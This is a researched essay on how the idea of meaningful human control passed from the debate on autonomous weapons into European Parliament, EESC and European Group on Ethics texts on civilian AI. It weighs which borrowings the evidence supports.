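# How European ethics bodies carried the language of human control from weapons to civilian AI

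## Human control in the weapons debate, and how to tell whether it was borrowed

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough knowledge of a machine, and enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation, coined the phrase in April 2013 while arguing about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Diplomats in Geneva took it up a year later. From 2017, advisory bodies of the European Union and the European Parliament applied the phrase, or similar ones, to civilian artificial intelligence, such as systems that rank job applicants or help doctors read scans. In 2024 the EU's AI Act made a related idea, human oversight, a legal duty for high-risk systems, the categories of AI subject to the Act's main obligations. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does.

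These dates suggest a single line of descent from killer robots to credit scoring, but documents support only some of the links. The others rest on similarities between texts, which are weak evidence because people have worried about controlling machines for about as long as machines have existed. Telling the two kinds of link apart requires some knowledge of what campaigners and states proposed for weapons.

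### The coining of the phrase

The phrase came out of a British dispute. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less restrictive. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and this would be legal provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

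Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compares the two statements and concludes that a promise of "human control" committed the government to very little. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, even when the weapon does everything else, so if that counts as control, the promise excludes nothing. The paper therefore asks the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involves.

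Article 36 named three requirements for human control but did not present the list as complete. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

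Much of Article 36's position depended on the words "over individual attacks". The organisation conceded that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Some existing weapons, including anti-missile guns on ships, already fire on sensor readings alone. People who defend their use rely on the operator's understanding of the sensor and on limits to where and how long it runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits.

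The term "human control" was already in use before 2013. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reviewed the earlier uses. A group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had warned of the loss of human control over lethal force, and the US Department of Defense used the words in a directive of November 2012. UNIDIR credited Article 36 only with the phrase "meaningful human control".

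### The elements that Roff and Moyes gave it

Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, began working on the idea in 2014 with Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, funded the work. The main product was an April 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016). The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second, which explains the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without really understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

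From there they proposed four elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The system behaves within known limits, it degrades gracefully when it breaks, and a practical user, as opposed to an ideal one in a laboratory, can find out what it is doing and why.
- Accurate information for the user. This covers the outcome that the user wants, the way the technology works, and the context in which it will run.
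- Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person starts the system while the information behind the decision still holds. Where a system runs faster than people can follow, the intervention may come from another system or process, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.
- Accountability to a certain standard. Identifiable people answer for what they start or fail to stop, and some responsibility also reaches the organisations that produce the system.

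Most of what is new since the 2013 list is in the first element, which concerns the machine itself. In a companion paper for Article 36 (2016), Moyes added a rule of thumb. In environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates independently over a larger area and for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under human control. Even an operator who understands the weapon perfectly may not know who will walk into its range in the next six hours.

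Roff and Moyes also describe control as something exercised before a conflict, in design, purchasing and training; during attacks; and afterwards, when investigators assign responsibility. Roff has since complained that readers missed this. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law prompted by a conference in Vienna, Roff insisted that the concept refers to processes and rules that humans make, and never meant physical control. Nobody controls an arrow after it leaves the bow, so requiring physical control at every moment would rule out even the bow.

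Very little in the four elements is about weapons. The two authors introduced them as conditions for human control over technology "in general terms" and turned to the use of force only afterwards. A hospital could adopt the whole list for an infusion pump. The part specific to war is the use of the attack as the unit of control, which Moyes derived from the law of armed conflict. The treaty rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which for Moyes can only mean human beings. Each attack therefore needs its own human judgment about a specific military objective at that time. If machines could carry out many strikes under one authorisation, "an attack" would grow from a tactical event into something like a campaign, and the legal judgment would cover each strike less closely.

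### Weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop

A second vocabulary was already in use. Five months before Article 36's paper, the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorts robotic weapons by the role a person plays. In the report's terms, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both with no human input or interaction.

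Human Rights Watch did not claim to have devised these classes, writing that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way. It also saw a weakness in the middle class. Supervision can be so limited that a weapon effectively has no supervisor, and Human Rights Watch counted such weapons as fully autonomous. In support it quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but thought oversight would be useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

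The US directive of November 2012 made similar distinctions in different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its "human-on-the-loop weapon" to the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and noted that the Pentagon's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The directive also set the standard that commanders and operators should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has preferred "judgment" to "control" ever since.

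Loop terms describe where a person sits in a process, while meaningful human control concerns whether that person's role makes a real difference. UNIDIR considered meaningful human control, Article 36's concept, the more precise of the two because it concerns the quality of control and places responsibility for each attack on human agents. Roff went further and called the loop an unhelpful construct. In Roff's view, arguments over whether someone is in, on or overseeing the loop become muddled because meaningful human control is a matter of processes and rules, not physical control over the weapon. The loop terms nevertheless remained in use, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group later applied a version of them to civilian AI.

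### Why diplomats liked "meaningful", and why critics call it empty

States held a first, informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and many of them welcomed the new phrase as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR gave several reasons for this. Governments and publics could understand the phrase without technical knowledge. They did not have to predict how the technology would develop, because the phrase described what they wanted to keep. It also fitted the existing law of war, which already assumes human judgment, and left room for ethical objections that a purely technical definition would exclude. Amoroso and Tamburrini observed in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that most delegations in the later Geneva talks stressed human control, whether or not they endorsed the phrase as a requirement.

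In Article 36's 2016 paper, Moyes defended the word "meaningful" against the alternatives. Moyes argued that "appropriate" depends too much on context and that "effective" and "sufficient" concern outcomes, while "meaningful" is broad and suggests human meaning rather than administration. Moyes acknowledged that the word marked a gap that states would have to fill by negotiation. According to Roff, Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for bringing governments into negotiations.

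Critics have objected to this openness. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* calls the idea intuitively appealing but says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". UNIDIR, though sympathetic, called "meaningful" inherently subjective. It showed that two governments could both vote for meaningful human control even if one thought control required an operator to approve each target and the other thought good design and thorough testing were enough, with nobody in the loop. Paul Scharre, an American analyst, also pointed out in 2014 that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that participants had proposed in Geneva.

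The United States has objected to the word "control" as well, arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quoted this with some approval in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). He then examined the most detailed official attempt at a definition, a list that the UN Secretary-General drew from states' submissions and published in July 2024. On that list, humans keep enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to exercise the judgment that the law of war requires, and the ability to limit tasks, targets, duration, area and scale. They can also change the system's mission, interrupt it or switch it off. Zamani objected that the list mixes legal obligations with engineering features, and that some of it makes no sense for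 some weapons, since a munition that picks its own target after launch cannot be called back.

Moyes answered the charge of vagueness by saying that any other adjective would leave the same question open. UNIDIR added that the law of war already uses terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". That is a fair defence of a phrase meant to start a negotiation, but it works less well for a legal duty, where an inspector or a judge has to decide whether somebody has met it. Still, "empty" overstates the case against Article 36's own version, which plainly rules out a weapon that proceeds from one attack to the next without a new human decision. Most of that meaning comes from the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were quoting the phrase without them. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European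 Commission, applied the shortened phrase to AI in general in 2018.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

The debate has taken place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. In November 2013, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts, 117 states parties agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014 on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call selecting and attacking the critical functions. In 2016 the members created a standing Group of Governmental Experts, which, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, has met every year since.

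Progress came late and slowly. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A Dutch chair then led delegations through successive drafts. By September 2025 they were arguing over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a term reported in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The term combines "judgment", the American word, with "control", the campaigners' word, and drops "meaningful".

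The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, contains the first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system: weapons and other components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without the human operator intervening. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) called the report a significant breakthrough but the description loose. Read literally, it could include sensors and analytical software that are not weapons, merely because they can feed data to a weapon.

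The report says less about human control than its drafts did. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it omits the drafts' references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethics. Predictability and reliability were the first two qualities on Roff and Moyes's list. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the cuts to certain states, including Russia and the United States. It also says that 76 states now supported negotiations on the basis of the text, including 70 voting members of the convention, which is a majority of its members.

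At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but a majority was not enough. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia would accept neither. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force to be decided later.

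News reports give this agreement slightly different weight. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, weakened by Russian opposition. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes 128 countries that will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations. In either account, the CCW has produced no binding rule on human control over autonomous weapons. European drafters who looked to Geneva between 2017 and 2024 could find a phrase, briefing papers and an active debate, but no treaty article to copy.

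### The European bodies and the force of their texts

The European texts come from bodies with very different powers. The European Economic and Social Committee, which brings together employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, gives opinions on EU policy. The European Group on Ethics (EGE) is an independent group that advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the ethics of science and new technologies. The High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), a group of outside experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018, wrote voluntary guidelines. Nothing these three wrote is binding. The European Parliament can pass a resolution, which states its position or asks the Commission to propose a law. The Commission may decline such a request but must give reasons. A Commission white paper only sets out ideas for consultation. A regulation such as the AI Act is binding law, adopted by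 the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Its articles create the duties, while its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give reasons and guide interpretation.

These differences matter for tracing ideas as well as for enforcing them. An ethics group can quote a campaigner and add a footnote. Borrowing is hardest to see in binding texts, where it matters most, because legislators do not footnote their articles and several committees may rewrite a sentence from a pamphlet before it becomes law.

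### Four kinds of evidence

Explicit citation is the best evidence of borrowing. UNIDIR, for example, credited Article 36 with the phrase and cited the April 2013 paper in a footnote. A citation proves that the writers knew of a source and connected it with a particular point, but not that the rest of their argument came from the same place. A drafter may cite a weapons paper for a phrase and take the safeguards from aviation. The absence of a citation proves much less, and in the articles of a law it proves nothing.

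Copied wording is strong evidence of borrowing when the words are unusual. The phrase "human control" is too common to show this, because ministers, generals and campaigners all used it before 2013. But UNIDIR and Roff both trace "meaningful human control" to Article 36, so a European text of 2018 that contains the full phrase very probably took it from the weapons debate, though not necessarily from Article 36 directly. Moyes noted that by 2016 the phrase had appeared in government statements and in an open letter from AI researchers, and a drafter could have met it in any of these. The loop terms are weaker evidence, because engineers wrote of a human in the loop of simulators and control systems long before the Geneva talks, and Human Rights Watch itself presented the classes as common usage. Borrowed wording also does not necessarily keep its original meaning, as what happened to "over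 individual attacks" shows.

Shared authors show that an idea could have passed from one document to another, but they are much weaker evidence of borrowing without shared wording. The clearest case on the weapons side, the pair of papers from April 2016, has both. Their four elements match almost word for word, Moyes contributed to both papers, and the companion paper acknowledges the work with Roff. Roff later served as an expert on the project that produced the US Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, so someone on the project could probably explain meaningful human control. Roff's presence does not establish whether any of the five principles drew on that idea, because committees have many members and do not always adopt what one member wants.

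Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of borrowing, and it is common in this field. Roff and Moyes framed their elements for technology in general, so a careful person writing about medical devices or trains could reach much the same list without having heard of the weapons talks in Geneva. EU data protection law has also restricted decisions about people based solely on automated processing since 1995, which gave the EU its own precedent. A resemblance to the weapons debate is a reason to look for a citation, a copied phrase or a shared author. If none turns up, the resemblance could still be due to borrowing, a common source or independent invention.

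Resemblance can mislead even a specialist. Zamani's account for the Lieber Institute links the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review new weapons. The organisation Article 36, which shares the provision's name, did mention weapon reviews in its 2013 paper, but it wrote that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over attacks, and it was asking for a new obligation. Dates can at least rule out some borrowings. The Secretary-General's list of July 2024 includes the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, and the AI Act also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system. The Act cannot have taken this from the Secretary-General's report, because the EU had already signed the Act into law on 13 June.

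## Two texts of 2017: "human-in-command" and the Parliament's rules on robotics

The European Parliament and the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) asked for human control over civilian machines before the European Group on Ethics did. The Parliament did so in a resolution on robots in February 2017, and the EESC in an opinion on AI that May. Both bodies knew about autonomous weapons, and the EESC backed a ban on them, but neither text contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The Parliament's best-known safeguard, the "kill switch", appears in almost the same words in a code of ethics for people who build care robots and similar machines.

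### A resolution about damages

The European Parliament first approached robotics as a question of liability. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for its Legal Affairs Committee, recounts that the committee set up a working group in 2015 to propose civil law rules, and that the group delivered a draft on 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, chaired the group and wrote the report. The report mainly addressed who should pay when a robot that keeps learning after its sale injures someone in a way nobody foresaw. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The Parliament doubted that the directive would be enough for machines whose behaviour their makers could not fully predict.

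The committee also requested a foresight study on robots and networked machines up to 2050. As van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos explain in *How will robots change our lives?* (2016), the researchers examined uses in daily life and disability care, healthcare, farming, manufacturing, energy, transport, and community security. The list does not include military uses. Their example of a hard case is an accident in a driverless car taking a child to school alone.

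The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whom it credits with the word "robot". A footnote quotes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm people and must obey them. The Parliament read these laws as addressed to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can turn them into machine code. It adopted the four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and pointed to the robotics committee of the International Organization for Standardization for technical standards. The resolution does not mention the Geneva talks, Article 36 or Human Rights Watch.

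The Parliament's texts mention weapons only in passing. The official summary of the committee's report, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as examples of machines that can already act with some independence. In the resolution, the Parliament wanted EU export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses to cover robots, and a model licence annexed to it forbids users to modify a robot into a weapon. None of these passages is about who controls the machine, and the drafters limited their general principles to "civil use".

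### What the Parliament meant by control

The broadest demand is in the third paragraph, where the Parliament considered it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Taken literally, this is stricter than anything Roff and Moyes proposed, and it is open to Roff's objection that nobody controls an arrow after it leaves the bow. The Parliament did not explain how to meet this demand. The paragraph next raises the risk that children, elderly people and people with disabilities will become emotionally attached to robots.

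The passages on particular uses are more concrete. For surgical robots, the Parliament wanted "supervised autonomy", in which a human surgeon makes the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out. This is close to Article 36's requirement that a human operator start each attack with a positive action. But the rule appears in a paragraph on surgeons' training and professional competence, and a drafter thinking only about hospitals could easily have written it.

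The Parliament also considered decisions that businesses, courts and public authorities take with the help of algorithms. It wrote that such processes need safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification". This is the part of the resolution closest to what the AI Act later regulated, but it appears only in a recital. In the numbered paragraphs, the Parliament called for these decisions to be explainable instead. It wrote that it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life, and that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records what they do and the logic behind it.

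In a paragraph on teamwork, the Parliament based joint activity between humans and robots on "predictability and directability", meaning roughly that each side can anticipate the other and that people can redirect the machine. This wording more likely comes from research on how people and automated systems work together than from Roff and Moyes, whose list of qualities also began with predictability. A single shared word can be misleading, and the paragraph also uses "common ground" and "joint activity", which are standard terms in that research.

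### Undoing an action and stopping a machine

The annex to the resolution contains a Charter on Robotics, made up of a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The engineers' code calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". It says a robot should have a model of which actions it can reverse and how to reverse them, so that a user can undo the last action or a series of actions and return to the "good" stage of the work.

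This works like the undo command in a word processor, and it suits a robot that has put a part in the wrong place. It has no counterpart in the 2013 and 2016 lists of requirements for weapons because nobody can undo a strike. Campaigners therefore focused on what people know and decide before a strike, whereas the Parliament could assume that at least some robot actions could be undone.

Under the licence for designers, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The kill switch made headlines before the full Parliament voted, when a news report on the committee's vote in January 2017 was titled *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). The International Business Times connected the idea with research by Google's AI division DeepMind, published the previous June, on a "big red button" for stopping a harmful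 program, and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent machine could outwit its operators. The World Economic Forum (2016) had also discussed the "red button", or "kill switch", in the debate on the long-term risks of AI.

The clause has an older and humbler source. Riek and Howard, in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, proposed rules in 2014 for people who research, design or sell robots that work close to humans. Laurel Riek is a computer scientist and Don Howard a philosopher, and both were then at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. Several of their sentences reappear in the Parliament's licences with small changes:

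| Riek and Howard, 2014 | Licences annexed by the European Parliament, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Kill switches "are required to the greatest extent consistent with reasonable design objectives" | Kill switches "should be consistent with reasonable design objectives" |
| "Maximal, reasonable transparency in the programming of robotic systems is required" | "maximal transparency is required in the programming of robotic systems" |
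| "Trustworthy system design principles are required across all aspects of a robot's operation" | "trustworthy system design principles across all aspects of a robot's operation" |
| "Human frailty is always to be respected, both physical and psychological" | "You should respect human frailty, both physical and psychological" |
| "the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures" | "the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures" |

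The resolution does not name Riek and Howard, but its phrase about video monitors is too specific to match theirs by coincidence. The wording may have passed through an intermediate document, since the Parliament acknowledged the help of its Scientific Foresight Unit and mentioned consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience. Riek and Howard wrote the phrase about robots that bathe and lift patients, as something for designers to consider. The Parliament put it in the licence for users, apparently because someone sorted borrowed sentences into new sections.

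The Parliament weakened the rule in one respect. Riek and Howard required kill switches as far as reasonable design allows, while the Parliament required only that the switches be compatible with reasonable design. The term "opt-out" also suggests that the switch was meant for the people who encounter the robot. Riek and Howard were concerned with patients, nursing-home residents and customers who have to deal with a robot they may not have chosen, and they asked whether people could opt out when a robot is operated remotely. Their kill switch lets the person facing the machine end the encounter. In the weapons debate, the operator can override the machine, but the people in front of it cannot.

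Riek and Howard mention autonomous weapons in their paper only in passing, when they set aside the problem of building moral reasoning into machines. They also deliberately left out the "Terminator" films and similar stories, because robot dystopias distract from more ordinary problems. The Parliament used their clauses but opened its own text with a reference to Frankenstein.

The Parliament left out some useful advice from Riek and Howard, who warned that a person may be "asleep at the wheel" when an automated car hands back control. They recommended systems that need occasional human input and hand over at planned moments, so that drivers keep their skills. On the same problem, the Parliament noted that the driver's reaction time is vital and asked the industry for realistic figures. A switch does little for someone who has stopped paying attention, and Thurnher made the same objection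 to weapons supervisors who act as rubber stamps. The Parliament also recognised that stopping a machine can be dangerous. It warned that somebody might hack or switch off a device implanted in a patient's body, putting the patient's life at risk.

By early 2017, the Parliament had language for undoing and stopping a machine's actions, and every part of it that can be shown to be copied traces back to civilian robotics. Later European texts that let a person halt a system, including the AI Act, therefore had a precedent in civilian robotics as well as in the weapons debate.

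### What "human-in-command" meant

The EESC adopted its opinion on 31 May 2017, by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur, who drafts an opinion and steers it through, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the group that represents workers. The opinion's main recommendation on control is a "human-in-command" approach, in which AI develops responsibly, safely and usefully, machines remain machines, and people keep control of them at all times. The term seems to have originated in English. The Dutch draft, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), leaves it untranslated, and the Polish version in the EU's Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), paraphrases it as "human control" and adds the English words in brackets.

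The opinion does not define "human-in-command", and the term's meaning varies between chapters. In the chapter on employment, it concerns workers' autonomy. The EESC observed that algorithms already allocate work without human intervention, that employers can use AI to monitor staff more closely, and that people who rely on such systems may lose important skills. It wanted workers to help develop the systems they would use, so that they keep enough autonomy and control, and some pleasure in the job. In the chapter on education, the EESC argued that people need training from an early age to keep that control.

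In its chapter on superintelligence, the EESC reported Stephen Hawking's fear that general AI would mean the end of humanity, and noted that some experts want a kill switch or reset button for a system that has run out of control. It neither endorsed nor rejected the switch. At the end of the chapter, it repeated its call for humans in command and added that the debate over superintelligence was overshadowing the effects of AI already in use.

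Muller gave "human-in-command" its widest meaning in the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. She said that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", and not only in technical control. Her examples were whether to let AI do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. A society or a workplace makes these choices before anyone switches the system on, whereas a human in or on the loop takes part in a system that is already running. The opinion leaves most of that choice open and calls only for somebody to establish which decisions AI may make and when a human should or must intervene.

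The term's origin is uncertain. The opinion's only footnote cites an earlier EESC opinion, and the text does not credit "human-in-command" to any of the people or organisations it names. The phrase resembles "human in the loop", but "human-in-command" was not one of Human Rights Watch's three classes of weapon, and it resembles aviation's "pilot in command" just as much. The rest of the formula has a closer model in the Parliament's demand, three months earlier, for human control over intelligent machines "at all times". The EESC knew the Parliament's proposals, because it criticised one of them.

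The Parliament had proposed considering whether to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. It listed this last among its long-term options and said that for the present responsibility must lie with a human. The EESC rejected any legal personality for AI. It argued that the threat of liability makes manufacturers careful, and that they would lose this incentive if the robot were liable instead. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies, because a human being is always ultimately liable behind a company. "Machines remain machines" therefore fits a dispute over liability law at least as well as it fits a fear of killer robots. Roff and Moyes also insisted that identifiable people answer for what a machine does, but the EESC had its own reason, which was to keep manufacturers careful.

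### The weapons ban beside it

The EESC set out its position on weapons in a separate recommendation and a separate chapter. In the recommendation, it supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the chapter, it wrote a little more cautiously that such a ban deserves serious examination. It welcomed the expert talks planned in Geneva for 2017 and wanted them to cover AI in cyberwarfare too. It also warned against terrorists obtaining AI.

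Neither passage mentions "human-in-command" or any other form of human control. The drafters cited Human Rights Watch, so they knew of the campaign, but they cited it only on the ban. The EESC could easily have linked the ban to "human-in-command", since banning a weapon is a clear decision on "if" to use AI. It did not, so the opinion gives no evidence that the term came from the weapons debate.

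The term's later history is easier to trace. According to EU Reporter, when the Commission announced its plan for an expert group on AI in March 2018, Muller said that the plan fully met the EESC's requests. She then joined the group, the High-Level Expert Group, whose 2019 guidelines list human-in-command alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. By then she had narrowed her own explanation of the term. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she argued in June 2018 that humans should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, and that a machine could take other decisions if a human "in command" could explain the machine's reasons.

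## The European Group on Ethics statement of March 2018

The phrase "meaningful human control", absent from both 2017 texts, appears in the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), dated 9 March 2018. The EGE called existing efforts to regulate AI a patchwork. It wanted the EU to lead a public process towards an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, and offered nine principles as a start. All fifteen members adopted the statement as their collective opinion. The Publications Office edition carries the usual disclaimer that the text is not the Commission's position.

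Jeroen van den Hoven, a member of the group and a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, drafted the statement. He was its "sole rapporteur", according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He was also working on meaningful human control over weapons at the time, which explains much about the text.

### Why only people can be autonomous

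The EGE put the word "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout, including in the title. In philosophy, the EGE wrote, autonomy is people's capacity to make laws for themselves and choose their own goals. It requires self-awareness and the ability to direct one's life by reasons and values. No machine can do this, however advanced, so calling one autonomous is "somewhat of a misnomer". The group accepted that the usage had caught on, and that in scientific and public debate the word means the highest degree of automation and independence from people.

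The EGE drew two conclusions from this definition, one about dignity and one about responsibility. It held that a system that is not autonomous in the philosophical sense cannot have the moral standing of a person, and that human dignity means "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern people and their environment. A factory may automate its handling of objects, but the EGE considered it unethical to manage people in the same way, even where this is technically possible. This conclusion about dignity is meant to protect people whom a machine sorts or judges, such as a loan applicant rejected by a program.

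The EGE argued that the ability to take responsibility, and to assign it to others, is part of what it means to be a person, and that moral, social and legal institutions all depend on it. The group used "responsibility" broadly, to include causing something, having to account for it, having to pay damages, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a particular role. It wrote that people cannot shift responsibility to a machine in any of these senses. The statement's next paragraph introduces meaningful human control as essential for moral responsibility.

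Those two paragraphs leave out a step. If a machine cannot be responsible, a person may not be either, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap. To reach a demand for control, the EGE also had to assume that somebody ought to be responsible and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not influence. It evidently held this view, since one of its opening questions was whether people will become moral "crumple zones" in systems of smart devices, put there only to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. With that assumption added, the argument holds for blame.

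The EGE's argument is less convincing for damages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and capacity. A company can therefore owe compensation for a machine that nobody there controlled in more than this simple causal sense. The EGE listed liability alongside blame without making this distinction.

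The EGE's position also conflicts with the Parliament's idea, from the year before, that a robot could be an "electronic person" liable for the damage it causes. The EGE held that responsibility, including liability, cannot pass to a machine in any sense. Its reason was that only persons can be responsible. The EESC had also rejected electronic personhood, but because it wanted manufacturers to stay careful. The EGE never mentioned electronic persons, although it cited the Parliament's robotics report in a footnote.

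Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven listed the three main ethical objections to autonomous weapons. Critics had argued that robots could not make the distinctions that the law of war requires, such as between fighters and civilians; that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control a person's life and death; and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. The EGE's two arguments, about dignity and responsibility, are civilian versions of the last two objections. This similarity suggests that the dignity argument came from the weapons debate but does not prove it, since the group said it had based its principles on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

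### What the group took from the weapons debate

The EGE wrote that the principle of meaningful human control "was first suggested for constraining the development and utilisation of future weapon systems", and a footnote credits "NGO Article 36, 2015". Neither the Parliament nor the EESC had explicitly cited a source for their language of control in 2017. The EGE's footnote gives no title, but it very probably refers to *Killing by machine*, which Article 36 brought to the attention of delegates in Geneva in 2015, according to the organisation's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons*. Van den Hoven's own paper cites *Killing by machine* for the same principle.

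The EGE also explained why it discussed weapons and civilian systems together. It wrote that autonomous weapons may carry a lethal payload, but their software is "not very different" from that of systems in "civilian domains close to home". This is true of many components. The same program might recognise vehicles for a drone or for a car park, for example. But systems with similar software do not necessarily need the same kind of human control. Article 36 wanted operators to understand the target and the effects of an attack, and neither of these depends on who wrote the weapon's software.

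According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, government experts in Geneva agreed in November 2017 that, because the technology has both military and civilian uses, their work should not hamper civilian research, development or use. Four months later, the EGE drew nearly the opposite conclusion, treating the shared technology as a reason to apply a principle about weapons more widely.

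The third link is that the statement pairs weapons with driverless cars. In debates about both, the EGE saw a "broad consensus" that people can be morally responsible only if they have meaningful human control. For cars, this was probably closer to a research programme at Delft than a consensus, and the best evidence comes from the group's own rapporteur. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that the concept had "so far almost exclusively been used in the political discussions on the ban" of autonomous weapons. They presented its use for cars as their own proposal, in a final section that they called a first exploration. Santoni de Sio had also written a white paper on the ethics of self-driving cars for the Dutch infrastructure ministry in 2016.

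The EGE hardly mentioned control in its detailed discussion of cars, and did not discuss whether the driver, the manufacturer or the road authority should be in control of a moving car. It recalled the first death in a car driving in "autonomous" mode, in 2016, and complained that the debate had narrowed to trolley problems, thought experiments about whom a car should kill when a death is unavoidable. In its view, these encourage people to count lives and forget who made the design decisions that led to the dilemma.

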